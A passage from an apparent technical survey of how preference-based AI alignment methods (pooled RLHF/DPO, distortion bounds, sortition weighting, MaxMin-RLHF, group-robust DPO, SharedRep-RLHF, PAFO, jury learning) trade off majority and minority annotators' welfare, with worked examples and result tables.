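Raising the minority's weight from 20% to 21% lowers pooled support for A to 0.496 and puts B first. If users receive the top-ranked response, each majority member loses 0.5 units of utility relative to the population-weighted model, each minority member gains 4, and average utility rises by 0.4. Agreement with the whole population's choices falls slightly, from 50.2% to 49.8%, so a study that measured only agreement would miss the gain in average utility.

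With τ at 0.1 and a starting model that produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces A 52% of the time before the change and 46% after it. If it were trained on the true average reward, it would produce A 2% of the time. Training on pooled comparisons would give that same policy only if the minority's weight were about 37%, and a developer can't calculate that weight without knowing how strong each group's preferences are.

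Votes and rewards diverge because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers B by 4 units already chooses it 98% of the time, so doubling the preference to 8 adds less than two percentage points. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90% of users slightly favour a response that the other 10% find offensive. The inoffensive response has the higher average reward, but DPO ranks the offensive one first.

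To explain why a reward model might target average reward, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses an old argument by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that individuals and society both have preferences over risky prospects that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. If society also treats people symmetrically, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities.

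The theorem requires utilities that are comparable between people, and annotators' pairwise choices provide these only indirectly. Bradley-Terry estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency. If an annotator picks B over A 98% of the time, the model assigns B a utility about 4 units higher than A's. A careful annotator with a mild preference can therefore get a larger gap than a tired annotator with a strong one. Giving a group more weight because its estimated preferences are strong is justified only if consistency reflects how much people care.

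Counting votes also has an advantage, since annotators could gain by exaggerating if the strength of their preferences counted. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. It proves that nobody can gain by misreporting when a rule uses only which side people take on each query and more support for a side never hurts that side. One such rule picks an annotator at random for each query and follows that person's choice. Ordinary pooled training gives people the same expected welfare as this lottery if developers train and deploy on the same mix of queries and the policy samples responses with the fitted choice probabilities.

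In the worst case, the lottery achieves almost none of the possible average welfare, because weak majority preferences override a small group's very strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the lottery lost only a limited fraction of that welfare in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' responses. The worst case may therefore be rare, but it is the one that matters most to a small group with a great deal at stake.

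### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average utility a training method can lose because it sees only comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}.$$

A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost, and 2 means that users may get half the utility that was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers response x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). With a larger β, users more reliably choose the response they value more.

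When each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

if there are many possible responses, however many users take part. D is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10.

The proof uses a population much like the one above, with β at 5. A 20% minority values one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Users split almost exactly evenly between the special response and any other, and evenly between any two of the others, so no method can find the special response except by luck. But its average utility is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 average for each of the others.

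Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses at least tie, on average, with those of any other policy the developer allows, without giving each response a score. The table gives the bounds for a policy that can move any distance from the starting model and for one that must stay near it.

| Method | Free to move | Must stay near the starting model |
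|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D(β) | D(β) |
| RLHF and DPO | at most D(β)²; at least about β when β is large | at least exponential in β; unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D(β) | at least D(β) |

The exponential result shows that counting votes can also lead to a worse outcome for a majority. Suppose that 97% of users value response c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while 3% value b at 1 and the other two at 0. Let β be 5, and let almost every comparison pit a or b against c. The majority choose c over both nearly every time, so their mild liking for a hardly affects the results. The 3% choose b over c nearly every time. Overall, b beats c in 3.6% of comparisons and a beats c in 3.2%, so the reward model ranks b above a even though the 3% get no extra weight. If the starting model almost never produces c and the policy has to stay close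 to it, training pushes the policy towards b, which has an average utility of 0.03, instead of a, which has 0.19.

This failure requires comparisons that concentrate on responses the starting model rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the starting model, but milder versions of the failure seem common. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew surveys and varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. The ranking of answers changed for 306 questions, and the top answer changed for 136. Weighting annotators correctly can't fix this, because the problem comes from which responses they compare.

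Distortion concerns the population's average, so a method with the lowest possible distortion can still leave a group badly off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. They examined the whole population and five groups within it, defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Compared with serving a coffee at random, Nash learning raised the population's average welfare but lowered the average for several groups. Measured against each group's own best mixture of coffees, distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under random serving.

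The researchers' own method, which uses each person's group memberships and can serve people differently, reached 1.08. It can match the bound D(β) for every group at once, even when groups overlap, but its margin of error for each group shrinks as more people are sampled from that group. A group one ninth the size of another has roughly three times the error. The method doesn't help when everyone must share one policy, because it works by serving people differently.

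### Which averages are well defined

If a developer does know each type of user's rewards, they can combine them into one score in many ways. Shirali and colleagues showed that most of these are ill defined. Only differences between rewards affect choices, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards should not change how a sensible rule ranks responses.

A rule that maximises the lowest reward given by any type fails this test. Suppose one type gives response 1 a reward of 1 and response 2 a reward of 2, while another type gives them 4 and 2. The lowest reward is 1 for response 1 and 2 for response 2, so the rule picks response 2. Adding 5 to the first type's rewards changes the lowest rewards to 4 and 2, so the rule now picks response 1, even though everybody's choices are the same. A weighted average passes because the shift raises the average for both responses by the same amount.

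Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards, plus a constant, pass in general. This excludes maximising the lowest reward or the product of rewards, but does not determine the weights. They regard equal weight for every person as the natural choice, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more.

The theorem covers only rules that score a response from the rewards for that response alone. It doesn't apply to a rule that measures each type's gain over a fixed reference response, because the constant cancels out. The result is therefore not an argument against protecting the worst-served group, for instance with weights that adapt during training, but anyone who does so must specify the baseline for measuring that group's satisfaction.

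### Why the data must show who chose

Anonymous comparisons don't reveal even the plain average. In the example with 80% and 20%, annotators chose A in 50.2% of comparisons. A population in which everybody favoured A by 0.006 units would produce the same figure, but A would have the higher average reward in that population, whereas B does in the original one. The two populations can't be distinguished using anonymous data on this pair, however much is collected.

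In their general proof, Shirali and colleagues strengthen everyone's preferences by some factor, such as ten, and add enough indifferent people that the original members make up a tenth of the population. The average reward of every response stays the same, but the comparisons move closer to an even split. As the factor grows, the ranking by average reward disappears from the data.

It helps to know which comparisons came from the same person. If each annotator independently judges A against B twice, the two answers match half the time in the population where everyone is nearly indifferent, but 62% of the time in the divided population, because the minority nearly always give the same answer again. To link comparisons this way, a developer needs only an identifier for each annotator, not their age or religion. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how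 much rewards vary between people, and approximately correct DPO for that variation.

An exact answer requires much more data. If every type labels every pair, a developer can recover the policy that is best for the average by training only on the pairs where all types agree. This works because the odds of a unanimous verdict for one response are the product of the types' separate odds, so they reflect the sum of the types' reward differences. Shirali and colleagues also proved that, with more than three types, no loss function that trains the policy directly can be guaranteed to find the right policy if it uses the disputed pairs. On a divisive subject, the developer would have to discard most of the data.

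The alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and relabel the data using the averages. This has the same drawbacks as keeping separate models, because training costs more and each model learns from a small sample. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. These gains are modest, and few developers collect the data needed to achieve them.

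Maximizing average welfare also doesn't protect everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' responses. Some of these people fared worse than if the system had chosen between responses at random, both under the policy with the highest average welfare and under ordinary pooled training. The researchers then set a minimum level of welfare for everyone, which is mathematically equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Average welfare fell as they raised the minimum.

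### A citizens' panel of annotators

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested population weighting on language models in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used sortition, which selects members of citizens' assemblies by lot, subject to quotas. Their quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, each separately, as in raking. The largest panel they could fill from PRISM's annotators under these quotas had 145 members.

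Many lotteries satisfy the quotas. Sana and colleagues used the one that makes the smallest inclusion probability (an annotator's chance of a seat) as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. People from scarce groups have better chances because fewer candidates can fill their quotas. With 900 majority and 100 minority annotators and a panel of 100 split equally between the groups, each majority annotator would have a 5.6% chance and each minority annotator a 50% chance. This nine-to-one ratio is the same as that of the weights that gave the two groups equal influence earlier.

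The researchers used these probabilities in two training schemes. The hard panel scheme draws one panel by lottery and discards everyone else's comparisons. The soft panel scheme keeps everyone and weights each annotator by their inclusion probability. Averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, the hard panel's loss equals the soft panel's. Both schemes also prevent annotators from gaining influence by labelling more pairs.

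| Training data | Comparisons | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool, unweighted | 57,750 | 1,394 |
| Soft panel | 57,750 | 1,394 |
| Hard panel | 5,737 | 145 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 9,541 | 230 |

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models of three sizes on each dataset. They judged the models against a constitution of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times. At the largest size, 8 billion parameters, the hard-panel model had a win rate of 0.618 against the full-pool model (95% confidence interval 0.602 to 0.634), and the soft-panel model had a win rate of 0.520 (0.506 to 0.534). The schemes ranked in the same order at all three sizes.

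These figures don't show who lost, because Sana and colleagues scored the models against a single constitution and did not measure satisfaction by annotator group. White or non-religious annotators, for example, may have liked the new models less, more or just as much. The study also used an automated judge in place of the public, although the judge's five rankings for each question agreed well with one another.

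The win rates are also weak evidence for representativeness itself. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. A British Catholic could fill a seat meant for an American Catholic. Yet the hard panel had a win rate of 0.576 against PRISM's own US sample on principles that Americans had written, so something other than closeness to American opinion probably contributed.

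The difference between the two schemes supports the same conclusion. They share a target, so better representation alone can't explain why one gained 12 points over an even split and the other gained 2. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so the hard-panel model was trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times and the full-pool model on each of its own twice. When they shortened the hard panel's training until its parameters had changed about as much as the full-pool model's, it still came first, by a slightly smaller margin. The difference could also be due to chance in which annotators were drawn for the panel, since the researchers trained on a single panel and the confidence intervals cover variation in the judge's rankings but not in the draw.

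## Protecting the worst-served group and what the majority pays

Population weights depend on a group's size, not on how well the model serves it. A group that makes up 10% of the population keeps 10% of the weight even if the trained model contradicts nearly all its choices. Worst-group methods instead keep adding weight to the group the model serves worst until another group is worse off.

### The worst-group objective

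Write S_g(π) for the satisfaction of group g under policy π, and p_g for the group's share of the population. Population weighting seeks the policy with the highest weighted average satisfaction. The worst-group objective seeks the policy under which the least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible:

$$\max_\pi \sum_g p_g\, S_g(\pi) \qquad \text{against} \qquad \max_\pi \min_g S_g(\pi).$$

The worst-group objective doesn't include the group shares p_g, so a group with a 2% share has the same claim to protection as one with a 40% share.

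The earlier example with many prompts shows how much the majority can lose under the worst-group objective. The minority chooses the majority's favourite response only 10% of the time, while the majority's support for it varies from 50% to 100%. If satisfaction means agreement with a group's choices, the objective raises the minority's weight until both groups have the same agreement rate. Whatever the minority's size, that rate is 57.4%, reached at a weight of about 43%.

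| Minority's share of the population | Majority agreement, population weights | Majority agreement, worst-group objective | Minority agreement, population weights | Minority agreement, worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.6% | 57.4% | 17.1% | 57.4% |
| 20% | 73.0% | 57.4% | 26.0% | 57.4% |
| 30% | 69.1% | 57.4% | 37.4% | 57.4% |

When the minority is smaller, each member of the majority loses more, and the loss affects more people. With a minority of 10%, agreement across the whole population falls from 68.9% to 57.4%.

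The objective also allows a large loss for the majority in return for a tiny gain for the minority, as long as the majority doesn't become the worst-served group itself. Once nothing more can help the worst-served group, how well the other groups do doesn't affect the objective, so it doesn't rule out levelling down, which means making those groups worse off without helping anyone.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

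*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned this objective into a training method. The objective comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off member.

The method doesn't need anyone to record the annotators' traits. The developer chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm then assigns each annotator h to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable:

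$$\text{group}(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{i\,\in\,\text{choices of }h} \sigma\big(r_u(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_u(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. One reward model assigns those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another assigns them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying each model's probabilities gives 0.504 and 0.12, so the annotator joins the first model's group. The developer then retrains each reward model on its group's comparisons, reassigns the annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

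At each step of training the policy, the developer calculates its average score under each group's reward model, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The group with the lowest result is the worst served, and the developer uses only that group's reward model to update the policy. When another group has the lowest result, training switches to that group.

This step compares reward levels across groups, so it has the flaw that Shirali and colleagues found in maximising the lowest reward. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group looks worst served. Mukherjee and colleagues, who later built on the method, acknowledge the problem. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of a response's features, a restriction that makes the groups comparable. But this is a modelling convention, not evidence about which group is actually worse off.

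### Why one reward model can't suit every group

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. The reasoning is easiest to see with two groups. If group u supplies a share η_u of the comparisons, pooled choice probabilities differ from the group's own by

$$p_{\text{pooled}} - p_u = (1-\eta_u)\,(p_{\text{other}} - p_u).$$

Suppose an 80% majority chooses response A 90% of the time and a 20% minority chooses it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 74%, 16 points below the majority's rate and 64 points above the minority's.

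The proof carries this distance over to the reward model, assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features whose size is at most D. The weights fitted to pooled data then differ from group u's own weights by at least ε(1 − η_u)/4D, where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. The theorem uses this bound to derive a minimum for the alignment gap, which is how much worse the group does under the pooled policy than under its own best policy. The minimum rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

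The same argument implies a gap for the majority too, though a smaller one. The theorem also doesn't show that a worst-group objective can close the gap for every group. Chakraborty and colleagues fit several reward models but still train one policy. Where the groups want opposite things, that policy can narrow one group's gap only by widening another's.

### Testing the claim that the majority paid nothing

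An early version of the MaxMin-RLHF abstract claimed that the method raised minority win rates by more than 33% without harming majorities. The published abstract dropped this claim, and the experiments support it only weakly.

Chakraborty and colleagues' smaller experiment used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In the simulated data, an 80% majority preferred positive reviews and a 20% minority preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The test was unlikely to show much harm to the majority, because each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted and a review can easily be both short and positive.

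The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results. The algorithm sorted all the annotators into the right groups by its fourth round. For comparison, the researchers trained single reward models on data with four ratios of majority to minority annotators. The table shows the accuracy of these reward models on one pair of groups, and the win rate of the trained policies against the original Tulu2-7B, averaged here over all three pairs.

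| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Even at a 2:1 ratio of majority to minority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. Compared with the model trained on 10:1 data, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by an average of 11.8 points and the majority's by 1.6. The claimed 33% matches the relative increase in the most favourable of the three pairs, where the minority's win rate rose from 45.1% to 60.0%.

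However, the researchers trained MaxMin-RLHF on groups of equal size and used skewed data only for the single reward models, so the comparison combines the effects of the method and of balanced data. On equal data, MaxMin-RLHF still did better for both groups in all three pairs, by an average of 1.4 points for one group and 4.3 for the other. But neither group was then a majority, so this result doesn't show how much a majority would lose.

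The test also used only 50 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for a single win rate therefore extends about 14 points either way, so the majority could have lost several points without the test detecting it. In any case, skewing the data from 1:1 to 10:1 in the majority's favour barely changed its win rate, so removing that advantage could hardly lower it.

### Weights that adapt during training

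Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to DPO. (The method shares its initials with group relative policy optimization, an unrelated training algorithm.) They measure how badly the policy serves a group by its average loss L_g on that group's comparisons, and they minimise the largest of these losses:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi) = \min_\pi \max_\alpha \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1.$$

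The right-hand side describes a game in which an opponent sets the group weights α to maximize the loss, while the developer trains the policy to minimize it. Each training step draws a comparison from some group g and calculates its loss ℓ. The algorithm multiplies that group's weight by exp(ηNℓ/N_g), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. It then updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. The factor N/N_g compensates for comparisons from small groups being drawn less often.

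A group's weight therefore depends on its accumulated loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.6 and 0.4, and η is 0.1. After 50 steps, the worse-served group has about 73% of the weight. In practice, its loss should fall as its weight grows, which slows the shift.

Using loss avoids the problem with constants, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. But the loss also varies with how consistent a group is. If a group's members choose A over B 55% of the time, even perfect predictions leave a DPO loss of about 0.69, nearly the same as a coin toss. For a group that chooses A 95% of the time, the loss can fall to 0.20. A worst-group rule based on loss may keep favouring a divided group that the policy already serves as well as it can, and it gives the policy little incentive to serve the consistent group much better than chance.

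To limit what the other groups pay, Ramesh and colleagues propose a mixture of average and worst-group loss:

$$L_\chi = (1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g.$$

The developer fixes the ordinary weights μ_g in advance, for example at the population shares. Training uses only these weights when χ is 0 and only the worst-group loss when χ is 1. For values in between, each group keeps at least (1 − χ)μ_g of the total weight. With a 90% majority and χ at 0.2, the majority keeps at least 72% of the weight, so the minority gets at most 28%. In the example with many prompts, when the minority gets the full 28%, the majority loses 4.4 points of agreement instead of 17.2, and the minority gains 17.8 instead of 40.3. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

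Their simulations tested three approaches on 300 comparisons from two groups: ordinary training, fixed weights that compensate for group size, and adaptive weights. When the groups differed only in size, fixed weights did nearly as well as adaptive ones. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, fixed weights changed nothing, while adaptive weights lowered the worst group's loss. These gains didn't always lead to better responses. In some settings, one version of the method overfitted and chose worse responses for the worst-served group than ordinary training did.

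The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country supplied between 309 and 712 questions. They treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one, which removed disagreement within each country from the data. Adaptive weights reduced the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, compared with ordinary training. Two countries gained weight and three lost it. If the group numbers in the charts follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, the two that gained were Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so having many comparisons doesn't guarantee that a group is served well.

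Ramesh and colleagues show results for individual countries only in charts, with no table for the three whose weight fell. Even with a table, the experiment would be a mild test of how much those countries lose, because each prompt named the country whose opinion the model should give. The countries competed for influence over training, but the model could still give different answers for Nigeria and Japan.

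### When the worst-served group is also small

Later work found a serious weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which dates from 2024. It trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons, so a small group's model is inaccurate. In the bound that Mukherjee and colleagues use, the error term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so cutting a minority's share of the same dataset from 20% to 1% makes that term about 4.5 times as large.

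They tested the effect with GPT-2 and film reviews. This time the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment and somewhat about length. The table gives average scores under each group's true preferences, where higher is better. The columns marked "shared" show results for the researchers' own method, SharedRep-RLHF.

| Minority's share | Minority score, MaxMin | Minority score, shared | Majority score, MaxMin | Majority score, shared |
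|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |

Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's score falls by 12% as its share drops from 20% to 1%. In a separate replication, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. The method therefore gives the least protection to groups with the fewest annotators, which often need protection because they have so few.

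The majority does badly as well. A policy trained on the groups' true rewards scores 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority, so the two groups' preferences are largely compatible. Yet with a 1% minority, MaxMin-RLHF scores only 0.445 for the majority, probably because training follows the errors of a poor reward model whenever that model gives the lowest score. The majority then loses out without any benefit to the minority, and better modelling can avoid that loss.

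SharedRep-RLHF keeps the worst-group objective but changes how the reward models learn. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that all groups judge responses by a small number K of common traits and differ only in how much each trait matters to them. If θ_u is the list of feature weights that determines group u's rewards, then

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u,$$

where the matrix B describes the K traits and w_u contains the group's K trait weights, which add up to one. In practice, the researchers add one shared layer to the reward model, followed by a separate output for each group. Everyone's comparisons train the shared layer, so the minority's data only have to determine its trait weights. With K at 2, as in the film-review test, the theory leaves a single free number for each group. The error bound then depends on the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's part of it.

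In the film-review test, SharedRep-RLHF raised both groups' average scores at every minority share. But the majority's win rate, which is how often a policy's responses scored higher than those of the policy trained on true rewards, fell when the minority's share was 1%, 5% or 10%. At 5%, it fell from 34.3% under MaxMin-RLHF to 15.4%, while the minority's rose only from 25.2% to 26.0%. An average can rise while the win rate falls if a method improves the worst responses but produces fewer excellent ones. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that MaxMin-RLHF's higher majority win rates may reflect a bias towards the majority, but the drop is still a loss for the majority's members.

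In a test on school mathematics problems, the groups' preferences conflicted more directly. Both wanted correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short ones and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning. With a 5% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's win rate from 4.9% to 25.3% and cut the majority's from 30.4% to 9.5%. The minority gained about as many percentage points as the majority lost, although the majority has 19 times as many members.

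MaxMin-RLHF served the minority better than SharedRep-RLHF did when the minority made up 15% or 20% of the data. At 20%, the minority scored 0.296 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.270 under SharedRep-RLHF, while the majority scored 0.522 and 0.599 respectively. A plausible explanation is that a group with enough data does better with its own reward model than with one limited to traits it shares with everyone else. The results also vary a good deal, and chance in training probably plays a part. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did worse with 5% of the data than with 1%.

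In a third test, on dialogue, the majority had the lower scores instead of the minority. The majority mainly wanted harmless responses, while the minority wanted only helpful ones. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority's win rate rose slightly, from 41% to 43%, so the two measures disagree again.

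These comparisons are all between worst-group methods. Mukherjee and colleagues give no results for a policy trained on a single pooled reward model, so their figures don't measure what a majority would lose in a move from ordinary training to either method.

### Seeking gains without losses

A newer approach drops the worst-group objective and looks for changes that help some groups without making any group worse off. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a personalised reward model, which takes a user's identity and past choices as input. This model can rank the same two responses differently for different users, so the groups don't have to share a ranking.

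Personalised models can still serve minority users poorly, because users with common preferences dominate the training data. On one of the two benchmarks, two existing personalised methods predicted minority users' choices with 50.3% and 34.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for an ordinary pooled model.

PAFO first trains a personalised reward model on everyone's data, which serves as the specialist for the majority. Training this model further on each minority's data produces a specialist for that minority. The developer then trains a final model on everyone's comparisons, starting from a copy of one minority specialist. For each comparison, the final model learns from the recorded choice and also learns to match the score difference given by the specialist for that user's group. After training, the developer can discard the specialists, and the final model doesn't need a label for the user's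 group.

The theory behind PAFO treats the matching step as another kind of adaptive weighting, in which a group gets more weight the further the final model falls behind the group's own specialist. This avoids the difficulty with divided groups, because a specialist can't predict inconsistent choices well either, so the gap between the two models is small. But the analysis assumes that the specialist is at least as good as the final model on every comparison, and it includes an error term that could be large. It therefore gives a reason to expect improvement for all groups but doesn't guarantee it.

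Zhao and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and two sets of simulated users. Personal-LLM had 100 users, and the 15 with the least common preferences formed the minority. DSP had 500 users, who each preferred one of five styles. The minority was made up of the users who preferred the three least common styles, with 5% of users each. The other two styles, with 25% and 60% of users, formed the majority. The table shows the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

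| Reward model | Personal-LLM, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 87.9 | 56.7 | 78.8 | 31.5 |
| Personalised | 89.3 | 70.3 | 78.4 | 69.7 |
| Personalised, minority reweighted | 90.1 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| Personalised, then trained on the minority alone | 74.5 | 86.7 | 49.4 | 82.7 |
| PAFO | 91.1 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 74.5 |

Compared with the pooled model, PAFO raises minority accuracy by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 on DSP. Majority accuracy rises by 3 points on Personal-LLM and stays level on DSP. Most of the minority's improvement comes from personalisation. On DSP, the ordinary personalised model already accounts for 38 of the 43 points, but it lowers majority accuracy by 0.4 points. PAFO adds 4.8 points for the minority and recovers about 0.3 points for the majority.

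Reweighting the personalised model gave mixed results. Zhao and colleagues tried giving minority comparisons 1.1 to 1.3 times the normal weight and kept the setting that was best for the majority. On DSP, the minority gained 3 points and the majority lost 2. On Personal-LLM, both groups gained, so even simple reweighting need not hurt the majority when the model can distinguish between users. On the Personal-LLM minority test, PAFO got only five more of the 300 choices right than reweighting did.

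On DSP, training on the minority alone raised minority accuracy by 13 points over the personalised model but cut majority accuracy by 29 points. PAFO avoids that majority loss by giving up much of the minority gain.

The evidence is limited because the users were simulated and, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, no people checked the results. The DSP majority also combines two groups with different styles, so its stable average could hide a loss for the smaller group.

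### Majority changes and minority gains side by side

Each row of the table below names two methods and shows how each group's results change when a developer switches from the second to the first. Changes in accuracy and win rate are in percentage points. Scores use a different scale in each test, so readers can compare the signs of score changes across tests but not their sizes. The majority loses most clearly when the groups want opposing styles or when training shifts heavily towards the minority. Both groups gain most clearly when the developer replaces a poorly estimated reward model or adapts to each user.

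| Study | Change of method | Test | Measure | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | MaxMin-RLHF on equal groups, from one reward model on 10:1 data | Three pairs of groups | Win rate | +1.6 | +11.8 |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Adaptive weights, from ordinary training | Five countries | Loss and accuracy | Charts only | Charts only |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | SharedRep-RLHF, from MaxMin-RLHF | Film reviews, 1% minority | Average score | +0.248 | +0.097 |
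| | | Film reviews, 1% minority | Win rate | −5.4 | +3.9 |
| | | Film reviews, 20% minority | Average score | +0.227 | +0.052 |
| | | Mathematics, 5% minority | Win rate | −20.9 | +20.4 |
| | | Mathematics, 20% minority | Average score | +0.077 | −0.026 |
| | | Dialogue, 1% minority | Average score | −0.210 | +0.055 |
| Zhao and colleagues | PAFO, from a personalised model | Personal-LLM | Accuracy | +1.8 | +4.7 |
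| | | DSP | Accuracy | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| | Reweighting, from a personalised model | Personal-LLM | Accuracy | +0.8 | +3.0 |
| | | DSP | Accuracy | −2.0 | +3.1 |
| | Training on the minority alone, from a personalised model | Personal-LLM | Accuracy | −14.8 | +16.3 |
| | | DSP | Accuracy | −29.0 | +13.1 |

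## Jury learning

Fixed and adaptive weights both set how much each group counts during training. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) leaves that choice until the model makes a prediction. A developer describes a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system predicts how real annotators who fit the description would judge the case.

Jury learning was developed to classify toxic comments on social media, not for reward models. The dataset has 107,620 comments, and five annotators rated each one from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each of the 17,280 annotators rated at least 20 comments. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier still gives each comment one label, usually that of the largest group.

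### From annotators to a verdict

The system first learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment, much as a film service predicts what each subscriber will enjoy. A neural network combines numerical representations of the comment's text, the annotator, and each group the annotator belongs to. The group representations help predict ratings for annotators who rated few comments, and the individual representation lets a prediction differ from the group's usual view.

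The developer then allocates the seats. A seat can specify one trait, such as "Black", or several, such as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The allocation can also depend on the subject of the comment. For example, six seats can be permanent and six can go to women when a comment is about the #MeToo movement.

To reach a verdict, the system fills each seat with a randomly chosen annotator who matches its description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the twelve predictions. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median of their averages. This "median of means" limits the influence of a few unusual juries or badly predicted jurors, but it can't correct an error that affects most juries. The system also reports how many juries would have reached the opposite verdict.

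On new comments, jury learning's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. The error was 0.81 when the network was given only the annotators' groups, and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that predicted the same rating for everyone. The ordinary classifier was off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.87 for White ones. Jury learning cut these errors to 0.65 and 0.60. Whose view prevails still depends on how the jury seats are allocated.

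### A verdict that turns on one seat

Suppose a comment mocks religious belief. Annotators for whom religion is unimportant have an average predicted rating of 0.6, and those for whom it is important average 1.6. If p_k is the number of seats held by group k and s_k is its average predicted rating, a twelve-seat jury's expected score is

$$v = \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k s_k,$$

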